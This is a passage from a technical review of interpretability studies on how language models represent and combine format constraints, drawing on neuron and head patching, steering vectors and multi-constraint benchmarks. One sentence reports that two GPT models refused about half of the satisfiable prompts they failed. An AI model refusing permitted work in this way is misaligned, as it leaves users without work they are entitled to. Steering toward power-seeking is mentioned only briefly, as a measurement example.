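The middle heads attended much more to the instruction's tokens than random heads or the same heads in the base model did. Restoring the middle heads had little effect, so they seem to carry a signal that the early neurons have to supply. Unlike most of the early neurons, the late neurons promote recognisable output tokens.

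Sun and colleagues also traced backwards from the 20 most important heads to the 200 neurons that contribute most to each one. On average, 35 percent of these neurons were also on the list that Weight Patching had produced directly, ranging from 25 percent for the no-commas constraint to 51 percent for the capitals constraint. This is far more overlap than random lists would have, but some overlap was bound to occur because both lists depend on the same weight changes and on gradients of the same similarity score.

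The stages occurred in the same order for the other five constraints. Copying the top 5 percent of heads and neurons into the base models also recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' compliance in all three Llama sizes tested.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tests a vision-language model that is asked to list items from right to left, against its default order. Sixteen of the model's 1,152 heads are both necessary and sufficient to carry this instruction out of the prompt. Blocking these heads from attending to the instruction returned the model to left-to-right order in 98.4 percent of held-out lists, while blocking 16 random heads from the same layers did so in at most 1.6 percent. The model still followed the requested order every time when the researchers blocked all the other heads.

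### How many components constraints have in common

The six constraints shared few of their highest-ranked heads and neurons. To check whether this mattered, Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one constraint in the base model and measured recovery on each of the six. Recovery was usually strongest on the constraint the neurons came from, and the others recovered partly.

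They conclude that the constraints share a general pattern but use partly different components. I think the data support this, but how much the components differ is uncertain.

A finding of "little overlap" between the neurons for two constraints needs to be compared with a chance level and a ceiling. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from the first 17 layers would share about 29, so an overlap of 300 would be about ten times chance, even though it looks small on a chart. The ceiling is the overlap between two lists made for the same constraint from different prompts, and noise in the ranking lowers it. In the 13B model, two ways of ranking neurons for one constraint agreed on only half of the top 1,000, so even constraints that used identical neurons might appear to use partly different ones.

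Weight Patching also finds only what instruction tuning changed. If the base model already had neurons that help with every format constraint, and tuning left them alone, copying their weights would change nothing and they would score zero. Stolfo and colleagues found that base models respond to instruction vectors from tuned models, so base models probably already have some of the components for following constraints, and the method could miss exactly those that constraints share. It also misses changes to attention heads' keys and values. Several heads in the newer Llama models share these weights, so Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output weights.

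### The same task asked in two ways

Little overlap between the heads used for two constraints would be stronger evidence of separate representations if the same task always used the same heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this by specifying each of about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with either an instruction or ten worked examples.

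Each head was scored by replacing its output on an uninformative prompt with its average output on prompts that specified the task, then measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. The 20 top heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had 7 heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets are mostly different, but they overlap about ten times as much as random sets would, which would share fewer than one head on average.

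The sum of the top attention heads' average outputs is a vector that makes a model perform the task without being told to. Vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding either alone, but doubling one of them did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from the larger size of the added vector.

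The set of heads depends on how the user specifies a task as well as on what the task is, so two constraints could use different heads because they are phrased differently. The study used three uninformative prompts as baselines. One was an instruction for another task, which still tells the model that it has a task, and the other two were unrelated text. Similar baselines would help in studying constraints. Comparing "use only lowercase" with another constraint should isolate the heads specific to lowercase, while comparing it with neutral text should also pick up heads that respond to any constraint. However, the study found similar heads with all three baselines.

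Two other experiments point to heads with narrow roles:

- *Instruction Anchor* (2026) studies models that receive an image and a text that disagree, along with an instruction about which to trust. Blocking the heads that settle this left the models' IFEval score almost unchanged. Blocking only the heads common to both versions of the instruction had little effect on which input the models followed.
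- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a model that grades text. Three late heads played the same role in two different grading tasks, but the heads that produced a numerical rating formed a different structure from those that produced a category label.

The grading result resembles a shared core with separate formatting parts, though its shared heads serve the judgement and not the format.

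### Neurons and experts for six kinds of request

Constraints could also share neurons that respond to any instruction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, using a method called SPARCOM. They used 1,200 prompts, split evenly among six categories: classification, code, general questions, text generation, mathematics and summarising. Half of the prompts in each category came from a language model and half from public datasets. In this report's terms, these categories are kinds of base request, not constraints.

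For each prompt, SPARCOM finds the neurons whose activations are most often above zero. It then computes the Jaccard similarity of the sets for two prompts (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) and averages it over all pairs of prompts from two categories. The study covered chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 60 small networks and a router picks four of them for each token.

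Sets of neurons from the same category overlapped more than sets from different categories, especially for classification, summarising, code and mathematics. Classification and summarising also overlapped strongly with each other. The choice of experts was likewise much more strongly correlated within categories than across them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues call the neurons that several categories share "general", and suggest that they handle the language of instructions in general.

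SPARCOM's method does not establish that, because it selects neurons that are active on most tokens, and some neurons are active on most tokens of any English text. Running it on paragraphs without an instruction would show how many of the general neurons it still selects. Overlap within a category also partly reflects vocabulary, since mathematics prompts all tend to contain numbers and words like "find". The selection does not test whether the model needs these neurons, so it is weaker evidence about sharing than the restoration experiments with 2,000 neurons.

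### Stored instruction states

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that a model stores much of an instruction at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They call the activations there "instruction vectors", but "stored instruction states" is a clearer name because these are whole activations, not average differences between activations.

The experiments used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, in three versions: the base model, one tuned on example answers, and one tuned further on people's preferences between answers. The main tasks come in pairs that share queries. For the adjective "cold", one instruction asks for the comparative ("colder") and the other for the antonym ("hot").

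The test removes the instruction and puts back only its stored state:

1. Run the model on the instruction and the query, and save the activation at the instruction's last token.
2. Run it again on the query alone, with a filler token in front.
3. Replace the filler token's activation with the saved one, at one layer or at several.
4. Measure how far the right answer rises in the model's ranking of next tokens.

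The answer became more likely, so the state at that one token is enough to specify much of the task. The model formed that state before it saw the query.

A linear probe identified the task from these states with more than 98 percent accuracy, even though each instruction appeared in 200 different phrasings. It did so for base models too, so tuning does not create the separation.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that replacing the activation at two layers raised the answer by more than the sum of the two separate effects. For the question of whether an animal can fly, replacing layers 3 and 7 together did far more than replacing either alone. Part of this could come from their main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank. If either layer alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, each gains 0.09. Both together might move it to rank 1, a gain of 0.99, even if each layer adds the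 same fixed amount to the answer's score. But they also measured that score directly and found the same effect. Testing components one at a time, as most of this research does, can therefore underestimate their effects. The abrupt collapse that Sun and colleagues saw when they switched off early neurons in groups is consistent with this. Whether the effects of two different constraints add up is a separate question.

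Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which heads pass information from the stored state to the answer. In the first layers, nearly the same heads were active whether the model was asked for a comparative, an antonym or an animal's colour, but in later layers the active heads differed. The researchers conclude that the early layers build the state in much the same way for any instruction, and that the state then selects the later pathway. They add that base models can form these states, but that the states select pathways only after tuning.

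The evidence that different tasks share early layers is thin. "Given an adjective, state its comparative form" and "Given an adjective, state its antonym" are nearly the same sentence, and early heads respond mostly to the words themselves. The paper's similarity scores for early layers compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task. The paper compares different tasks only by how alike their charts look. The experiments also used only the 1B models, and the tasks are again base requests with one-word answers.

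The instruction about flying has two sentences, and the second, "Print 'yes' or 'no'", is a format constraint. More of the influential pathways started at the first full stop than at the second, and the heads active at the second looked markedly different. This suggests that the model stored the request at the end of the first sentence and handled the format differently. This is only one example, but the experiment would be easy to extend by adding a sentence to the same request that requires lowercase, a certain length or a keyword.

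### A shared sequence of stages is not a shared subspace

Sun and colleagues' main finding is that, for each constraint, neurons in early layers supply a signal, attention heads in middle layers route it, and neurons in late layers act on it. A shared subspace would mean that the signals for different constraints lie along the same directions.

Some of the sequence follows from the architecture. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so a constraint in the prompt can only affect the answer through them. The components that decide the next word also have to come late. We would therefore see a routing stage followed by an output stage even if constraints shared nothing else. The more informative result is that, for all six constraints, tuning placed the source of the signal mainly in early neurons.

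In the experiment with 2,000 neurons, restoring the neurons for one constraint partly restored the others. This could happen because the constraints share neurons or because different neurons write along the same direction. Suppose again that each instruction vector is $v_c = s + t_c$, with all the parts at right angles, and that the six vectors have equal lengths. Restoring the neurons for capitals adds $v_{\text{cap}}$ to the base model's activation. If we measure recovery by how far the activation moves along each vector, relative to that vector's length, recovery on the quotation constraint equals the cosine between the two instruction vectors. This cosine is the fraction of each vector's squared length that comes from $s$. If it is half, the neurons for capitals restore half of the quotation signal even if the two constraints have no neurons in common. Partial recovery is therefore as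 good evidence for a shared direction as for shared neurons. The cosines for the 15 pairs of vectors would help separate the two explanations, but they are not among the reported results.

Two constraints that rely on different neurons may still share a direction in the model's activations. Comparing the spaces spanned by the two sets of neurons' output directions would not show this, because large sets overlap by chance. Activations in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 dimensions, so the output directions of 2,000 neurons span about two thirds of the space, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap score of about 0.65. A better test is to compare the total change that each set makes to the activation at layer 17, which is a single vector for each prompt. If these vectors are nearly parallel for two constraints with few neurons in common, the constraints share a direction that mostly different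 neurons write.

### One constraint in detail: length

Researchers understand how models follow length limits better than how they follow any other constraint. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at a fixed width of 15 to 150 characters, breaking at the nearest word boundary. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well. The limit is not given in the text, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines and then count characters, though tokens do not show how many characters they contain.

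Five heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly, each head multiplies the number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. These five heads explain 93 percent of the variance in the character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97 percent.

The average activations for the 150 counts lie on a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace, so the model does not store the count along a line. A linear probe on one direction still predicts the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$).

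The model compares the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines, which it represents at the line-break tokens on a curve similar to the one for the character count. Certain attention heads rotate one of the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The query and key therefore match best when the line is close to its limit. This would not work if the count and the width were each represented in one dimension, because their product grows with both and does not peak where they are equal. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of how many characters are left.

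In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't, and it predicts real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by intervention. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for 42 with the one for another count, only within the six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing the subspace hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. They also disrupted the counting heads by inserting "@@", which marks positions in files of code changes. The heads then attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model got worse at predicting the break.

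A probe for a length limit would probably find one direction, so comparing such probes across constraints would miss most of the curve. The model also represents characters left and word length in separate subspaces, even though both belong to a single constraint, so separate subspaces do not imply separate skills.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) then found similar geometry for a limit that the user does state. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write, for instance, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always hit the target length when it was below 11 words.

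The researchers took the activation at the token "-word" from a prompt with a shorter target and put it into a prompt with a longer one. The model then tended to produce the final word early. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and stopped abruptly afterwards, so later tokens must read the length at layer 18. Three heads in that layer read it. One is most active early in the sentence, one becomes active around the middle, and one peaks at the end, so their combined output grows as the sentence approaches the target.

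The same heads also handle lengths that the prompt doesn't request. In prompts with several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at the closing mark of each string. Replacing the activations there with those for another length made the model predict that the next string would end at that length. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the keys that the countdown heads use for requested sentence lengths, random strings and DNA sequences. Each length in one kind of text matched a proportional length in another, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. The model therefore seems to use one code for length, scaled differently for words, characters and other units.

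This is the clearest case of constraints sharing both components and a subspace. It makes the separate subspaces that Rocchetti and Ferrara found for character and word counts in Llama 3.1 8B look like weaker evidence for separate representations. Their probes compared finished texts with requests and could have used cues other than the countdown. The models also differ in size, and the smaller one may not have the same heads.

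It is less certain how widely the model uses the countdown. Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the heads' output and ran them on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, table cells and cryptographic hashes, and throughout a haiku. But the researchers hand-picked these examples from those with the highest activation, and a probe's response does not show that the model relies on the heads in that text. Nothing here links length constraints to constraints on capitals or commas, which do not require a countdown.

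## What a compositional account predicts when constraints are combined

On the compositional account, a model has a limited set of skills, such as counting, stopping on cue and suppressing a word. Each constraint draws on a few of these skills, and the model coordinates them while it writes. The account generalises from cases like the countdown heads in Llama 3.1 70B, which the model uses for several kinds of length limit. Rocchetti and Ferrara favour this account over a universal mechanism, but they studied one constraint at a time, so prompts that combine several constraints allow further tests.

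### The account as a formula

Let $v_c$ be the direction that encodes constraint $c$, such as its instruction vector. The account amounts to

$$v_c = \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{cj}\, g_j + r_c$$

The orthogonal unit vectors $g_1, \dots, g_K$ are the directions of $K$ skills. The weight $a_{cj}$ measures how much constraint $c$ uses skill $j$, and most weights are zero. The remainder $r_c$ is specific to constraint $c$. Using one direction per skill is a simplification, since Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six dimensions to count characters. The formula also leaves out coordination, such as when each skill is used in the answer.

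The other hypotheses are special cases of the compositional account. If there is only one skill and no remainder, every $v_c$ points along $g_1$, and all constraints share one subspace. If every weight is zero, $v_c = r_c$ and the constraints are fully separate. If one skill has a nonzero weight for every constraint, that skill is a shared core.

Between the extremes, the overlap between two constraints depends on the skills they have in common:

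$$\cos(v_c, v_d) = \frac{\sum_j a_{cj}\, a_{dj}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

Suppose a word limit uses counting and stopping on cue, so its direction is $g_1 + g_2$. A fixed ending uses stopping on cue and a component of its own, $g_2 + r$, and a comma ban uses suppression and a component of its own, $g_3 + r'$. The directions for the word limit and the fixed ending then have a cosine of 0.5, and the direction for the comma ban is orthogonal to both.

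### Five predictions

With the same noise as in the earlier example of nine constraints, these three directions give concrete numbers.

- Transfer follows shared skills. A probe trained on the word limit scores 0.76 on the fixed ending and 0.50 on the comma ban. A core common to all three would give transfer to both.
- Erasing a skill harms every constraint that uses it, and no others. Deleting $g_2$ lowers the probes for the word limit and the fixed ending from 0.92 to 0.84 and leaves the comma probe at 0.92.
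- Researchers can add instruction vectors together. Vectors for constraints with no common skill should work as well together as they do alone.
- Joint success is close to the product of the separate success rates when the skills are independent. Ten constraints that each succeed 90 percent of the time should all succeed with probability $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. If they depend on the same skill, they tend to fail together, and joint success can be as high as 0.9. If they compete, it can fall below 0.35.
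- New constraints built from known skills need no training. A model that can count words and end on a question should manage "end with a question of exactly six words" without practice.

The transfer and erasure experiments on nine tasks support the compositional account only weakly, because the groups of related tasks differed between models. Testing the prediction about learning new constraints requires training experiments. Experiments with combined prompts and combined vectors provide evidence about the other two predictions.

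### Steering two constraints at once

If a researcher adds $v_d$ to an activation that already contains $v_c$, the activation's component along $v_c$ changes by $\lVert v_d\rVert \cos(v_c, v_d)$. This change is zero when the two constraints share no skills. Otherwise, adding either vector also changes the activation's component along the other.

Early attempts to combine vectors worked poorly. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) merged the vectors for several behaviours into one and got a substantial effect only for myopia, a preference for short-term rewards. Injecting the vectors separately at different places in the model worked better, reliably steering myopia and wealth-seeking, but the effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views remained minor.

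Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 with two pairs of constraints, one combining format and length, the other combining lowercase text and a banned word. They injected the vector for each constraint at the layer that had worked best for that constraint alone. Compliance rose on both constraints in each pair.

This fits the prediction, but the test is lenient because each pair combines constraints that plausibly need different skills, so the account predicts little interference. A word limit and a fixed ending would be a harder pair. The vectors were also applied at different layers, where their effects do not necessarily add, as the experiments with stored instruction states showed. Improvement on each constraint separately also does not show how often an answer met both.

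Vectors with a large common part are harder to combine. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat along pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87. They compared, mostly on multiple-choice questions, adding a fixed amount of each vector with setting the activation's position along each vector to a target value, as Stolfo and colleagues do for format constraints.

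Setting traits to target values one at a time can fail when their vectors overlap. Suppose an activation starts at 0 along both vectors, their cosine is 0.87, and we want the first trait at 10 and the second at −10. Adding 10 units of the first vector moves the activation to 8.7 along the second. Bringing that down to −10 requires subtracting 18.7 units of the second vector, which lowers the first trait from 10 to −6.3.

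Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by setting both traits at once. They write the part of the activation in the plane of the two vectors as $z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2$ and set $z_1$ and $z_2$ to their target values. Changing one coordinate does not affect the other, so the order does not matter. They call this orthogonalisation, but they still shift the activation along the original vectors, and later layers still receive two overlapping signals.

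The table shows how much the score for one trait varied when the strength of the other was changed, averaged over ten ordered pairs of traits with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87. Lower is better.

| Method | Variation caused by the other trait |
|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.51 |
| Setting one after the other, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting one after the other, measured trait second | 0.36 |
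| Setting both at once | 0.83 |

Setting both positions at once treats the two traits alike but does not remove the interference between them. It also improved results for wealth-seeking and myopia, whose vectors are almost orthogonal, so some of the improvement must come from setting a position along each vector instead of adding a fixed amount of it.

Another of their experiments shows that the effects of steering vectors, including unwanted side effects, can add almost exactly. The unsteered model scored 85 percent on sycophancy and 61.5 percent on warmth. Steering against sycophancy alone cut warmth to 26.5 percent, and steering toward warmth alone raised it to 66 percent. If these effects simply added, doing both would give a warmth score of 31 percent, and the measured score was 30 percent.

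Sycophancy and warmth are traits rather than constraints, so this does not show how vectors for lowercase and word limits would interact. Cosines between instruction vectors would indicate where to expect interference, and the compositional account predicts the largest cosines between constraints that use the same skills.

### Why separate skills might lie in orthogonal subspaces

Skill vectors can be added without side effects only if their directions are orthogonal. Shai and colleagues found that small transformers kept five independent processes in orthogonal subspaces, and they also give a theoretical reason to expect this.

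To predict the next token, a model needs beliefs about the hidden state of whatever produced the text. Suppose that state has three parts: the language (three options), whether commas are allowed (two) and the number of words left (say, 50). A model that tracks every combination needs a probability for each of $3 \times 2 \times 50 = 300$ states, which takes 299 numbers because probabilities add up to 1. If it tracks each part separately, it needs only $2 + 1 + 49 = 52$. With $N$ parts of $d_n$ states each, the two requirements are

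$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

The separate version loses nothing if the parts are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the text so far, learning one part would reveal nothing about the others. Shai and colleagues prove that each new token then updates the beliefs about each part independently, and that a linear map converts the full set of beliefs into separate pieces in orthogonal subspaces without losing information.

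If the parts are linked, a model that tracks them separately loses the information in those links. When Shai and colleagues trained transformers on linked processes, the models still learned to track the parts separately first, even though this was somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions only later in training.

A compositional account suggests that models will represent some pairs of constraints more separately than others. The language of an answer gives little information about how many words remain. But a word limit and a sentence count are linked, because a model with eight words left cannot write four more ordinary sentences. A model that tracks them in orthogonal subspaces could represent both numbers accurately and still plan badly.

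The theory and its main experiments differ from instruction following. The theory concerns what a model infers about the source of a text, whereas a constraint is a demand from the user. The main experiments used four-layer transformers that read sequences of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 433. The closest example in a large model is how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, which involves only one constraint.

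### Success rates as constraints accumulate

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives the most detailed data on the product rule. Each prompt in its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, is a request for a short text with 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36, such as an exact number of sentences, a ban on one letter, alphabetical order or a Markdown table. Programs check every constraint. The study covers 15 models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.5, and 4,527 prompts.

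With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7 percent of the time on average. With eight, they met any given constraint about 41 percent of the time and all eight 5.7 percent of the time. Joint success, the rate of meeting all the constraints at once, fell below 4 percent at nine constraints and below 2 percent at eleven. In fitted curves, which describe both declines well, the success rate for individual constraints loses about 8 percent of its value with each added constraint, and joint success loses about 31 percent. GPT-5.5 still met all six constraints at least half the time when given six, and Claude 4.7 Opus met all five at least half the time when given five. For 12 of the 15 models, joint success was below one half by the third constraint.

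Vasileva attributes the collapse to nearly independent failures that accumulate. The evidence is the correlation $\varphi$ between the outcomes of two constraints in the same answer. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if the constraints always succeed or fail together. Over 601 pairs, $\varphi$ averaged 0.067, and 54 percent of pairs were within 0.05 of zero.

Independence can't be the whole explanation, though. If eight independent constraints were each satisfied 41 percent of the time, all eight would be satisfied in 0.08 percent of answers, and the measured rate is about 70 times higher. Some of the gap comes from pooling very different models, because a few strong models produce most of the joint successes. The table removes that effect by applying the product rule to each model's own published rates and averaging the 15 results.

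| Assumption about eight constraints | Share of answers that meet all eight |
|---|---|
| Each is as easy as it is alone, and outcomes are independent | 15% |
| Each has its measured rate among eight, and outcomes are independent | 1.5% |
| The same rates, with a correlation of 0.067 between every pair | 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

The drop from 15 to 1.5 percent shows that constraints make one another harder. GPT-5.5 met 98 percent of constraints given alone and 80 percent of those given in groups of eight. If each constraint relied on its own skill and the skills did not compete, these rates should be the same. Vasileva finds no evidence that prompts with more constraints contain harder ones. Particular pairs of constraints may not interfere, but each added constraint lowers the success rate of the rest.

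The rise from 1.5 to 5.7 percent shows that successes cluster in the same answers. The correlation of 0.067, though small, nearly doubles the joint success rate if every pair has it, assuming that a model's chance of success varies from answer to answer following a beta distribution. The same clustering appears within single models. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met each one 85.8 percent of the time, so the product rule predicts that it would meet all six 40 percent of the time, but the measured rate was at least 50 percent.

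Clustering could mean that constraints rely on a common skill, but it could also have simpler causes. Some prompts happen to contain only easy constraints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal can fail many constraints at once. The reported correlations are medians across models, which would hide the effect of refusals by some of them. The output limit also matters, since raising it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second.

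Vasileva also reports that models exceed the success rate predicted by assuming constraints are independent, by 26 percentage points with one constraint and by about 1 point with twelve. With one constraint there is nothing to combine, so the gap should be zero. The prediction is probably too low because it uses each constraint's success rate over all prompts, including those with many constraints.

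Some constraints become much harder to satisfy than others when constraints are combined. Structural constraints, such as exact counts of words or paragraphs, lost about 7 percent of their initial success rate per added constraint, twice as much as lexical ones, such as including a given word. Avoiding a given word barely got harder. Success tended to fall fastest on constraints that models often nearly satisfied, such as never repeating a word. Vasileva proposes that these constraints need continuous tracking and use up a common, limited resource.

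On the compositional account, that resource could be a tracking skill that several constraints share. The evidence is mixed. Avoiding a letter also needs continuous tracking, and Vasileva lists it both among the constraints that decline fastest and among the three that kept more than 80 percent of their initial success rate. Asking models to plan before they wrote did not help, though a written plan might have been expected to help if the main difficulty were coordinating skills.

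Models show a similar decline on instructions about code. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that most of the leading models followed all of their instructions less than half the time once there were three or more, and it explains this by the product rule. For three instructions, the rule alone predicts a rate under one half only if a model's success rate on each is below 79 percent. The best models followed a single instruction just under 90 percent of the time, so the rule predicts as much as 73 percent for them on three. The rule may therefore fit weaker models better than strong ones.

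*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang et al., 2026) tests seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on up to 20 constraints at once. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, reviews, help-page entries and memos, with constraints drawn from a pool of 21. Qwen3 8B had the highest compliance up to about six constraints. All the models' results fluctuated between 7 and 15 constraints, and nearly all dropped clearly above 15.

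MOSAIC's decline looks gentler because its score is the average share of constraints met, not the share of answers that meet all of them. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 93 percent across the 21 types. If it met each type independently at that type's rate, it would satisfy all 21 in 18 percent of answers. MOSAIC also gives full credit for a partial score of 0.5 or more. Its curve therefore shows that models meet individual constraints less often when the list is long, but it cannot test the product rule.

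### Constraints that help or hinder one another

If skills matter, constraints that use the same skill should tend to fail together. In Vasileva's data, the strongest correlations were all between constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, the correlation was 0.50 between an exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. If the model writes four sentences when both constraints require five, it fails both.

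That would happen however the model represents the constraints. A more informative comparison is between constraints of the same broad kind, which might need the same skill even when they concern different features. Their average absolute correlation was 0.087, compared with 0.067 for constraints of different kinds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was much clearer when constraints were grouped by the feature they depend on (0.113 against 0.058). So far, the failures are evidence of dependencies in the text but not of shared skills.

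In an earlier conference abstract by Vasileva, one ability does seem to matter for every constraint. Ten vision-language models had to select objects in generated scenes that satisfied up to eight constraints. The correlation between failures was 0.89, and a single factor, which Vasileva interprets as perception, explained 87.9 percent of the variation in joint failures. Models that perceived the scene accurately did almost as well with many constraints as with few. Failures in text would look more like this if every written constraint depended on one skill.

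MOSAIC found that success on some constraints was negatively correlated with success on others. In Llama 3.3 70B, meeting a target reading ease had a correlation of −0.28 with using required keywords, and nearly all the models showed the same conflict, probably because long keywords make a text harder to read. In Qwen3 8B, adding a special opening marker had a correlation of −0.53 with answering in JSON, because text before the opening brace breaks the format.

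Some of MOSAIC's positive correlations rest on very few failures. The largest one described, 0.87, is between clear purpose and unambiguous language in DeepSeek-R1 8B. That model met each constraint in at least 99.8 percent of about 2,000 answers, so a few poor answers could account for the correlation. A single language model also judged both constraints.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, define these influences for ordered pairs. Constraint $i$ interferes with $j$ if answers that satisfy $i$ satisfy $j$ less well than answers do on average, and it enhances $j$ if they satisfy it better. If the difference is very small, the influence is neutral. The cost of placing $j$ after $i$ is the relative drop

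$$w_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S_j] - \mathbb{E}[S_j \mid S_i \geq \tau]}{\mathbb{E}[S_j]}$$

where $S_j$ is the satisfaction of constraint $j$, from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the level that counts as satisfied. For example, if $j$ succeeds in 80 percent of all answers but in 40 percent of those that satisfy $i$, the cost is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues treat a cost above 0.3 as interference. Across three benchmarks, they classify 27.3 percent of cases as conflicting and 31.8 percent as isolated, meaning that the model fails to connect the constraints and may overlook one.

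To reconcile constraints such as "comprehensive" and "within 200 words", a language model writes a "bridge" constraint, which might ask for short sections with bullet points for key details. The whole method raised GPT-4o's success on IFEval constraints from 78.9 to 88.7 percent. Without the bridges the figure was 84.5 percent, so they account for a little under half of the gain. A bridge may work by naming a skill that serves both constraints, or just by repeating them in other words.

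The estimates come from 11 sampled answers for each instruction, so the label on any single pair is unreliable. Still, Zhao and colleagues find much more conflict than Vasileva, who mentions no negative correlation stronger than −0.055. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study chose its prompts. Vasileva's generator discards combinations of constraints that cannot be satisfied together, which removes about 32 percent of combinations at four constraints and 98 percent at twelve. It also sets numbers such as word counts within ranges that leave room for the other constraints. Ordinary requests are not filtered this way, so "nearly independent" applies to constraints selected for being compatible.

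### Thinking changes constraint classes in opposite directions

If one mechanism handled all constraints, a change in how the model works should make all of them easier or all of them harder to follow. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* tested this with five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, that can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The weights and prompts were the same in both modes.

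Thinking lowered the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. But 10 to 20 percent of prompts switched, some from success to failure and others from failure to success. The paper sorted the 25 constraint types into three classes by how compliance with them changed.

| Class | Examples | Change with thinking, five Qwen3 models pooled | Range in four Hunyuan models |
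|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Word count, letter frequency, number of placeholders | +5.3 points | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | Lowercase, no commas, fixed ending | −8.5 points | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral (11 types) | JSON, banned words, number of sentences | +0.6 points | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The Qwen3 results were almost bound to fit the classes, because the paper derived the classes from those results. The Hunyuan models are a fair test, because the paper fixed the classes before applying them to those models. All four Hunyuan models improved on Planning and got worse on Precision, which is evidence against a single mechanism.

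Length explains part of the Precision penalty, because a longer answer has more places for a stray capital or comma. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the penalty shrank to about 2 points, while the Planning gain stayed between 3.6 and 4.7. The researcher also copied prompt activations from the mode that had succeeded into the mode that had failed. At least one such copy fixed the failure in 52 percent of Precision cases but only 31 percent of Planning cases. This fits the idea that Planning benefits more from the reasoning text itself.

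None of this shows that the types within a class use the same skill. Word count and letter frequency are in the Planning class, but counts of sentences, paragraphs, bullet points, keywords and capitalised words are all in the Neutral class. If a model had one counting skill that thinking improved, all of these types should have benefited.

### Skills named after the fact

A general objection to the account is that, with enough skills and free weights, its formula can describe any set of results. For example, a defender could explain the counting result by saying that word counts and sentence counts use different counting skills, or that sentence counts also use a skill that thinking damages.

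The limit comes from comparing the number of free weights with the number of similarities. Nine constraints have 36 pairwise similarities. With $K$ skills, the formula has $9K - K(K-1)/2$ free weights, where the subtracted term accounts for rotations of the skill directions, which don't change the similarities. Three skills use 24 weights and leave 12 similarities for the account to predict. Five skills use 35 and leave one. Six skills have more weights than there are similarities, so the account can no longer be tested this way. This is the standard counting rule of factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations by a few hidden causes.

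The compositional account is easier to test with more constraints. The 25 constraint types in IFEval have 300 pairwise similarities, and an account with five skills has 115 weights to fit, which leaves 185 similarities to test it against. Rocchetti and Ferrara's nine tasks are too few for this test unless the researcher limits the number of skills in advance.

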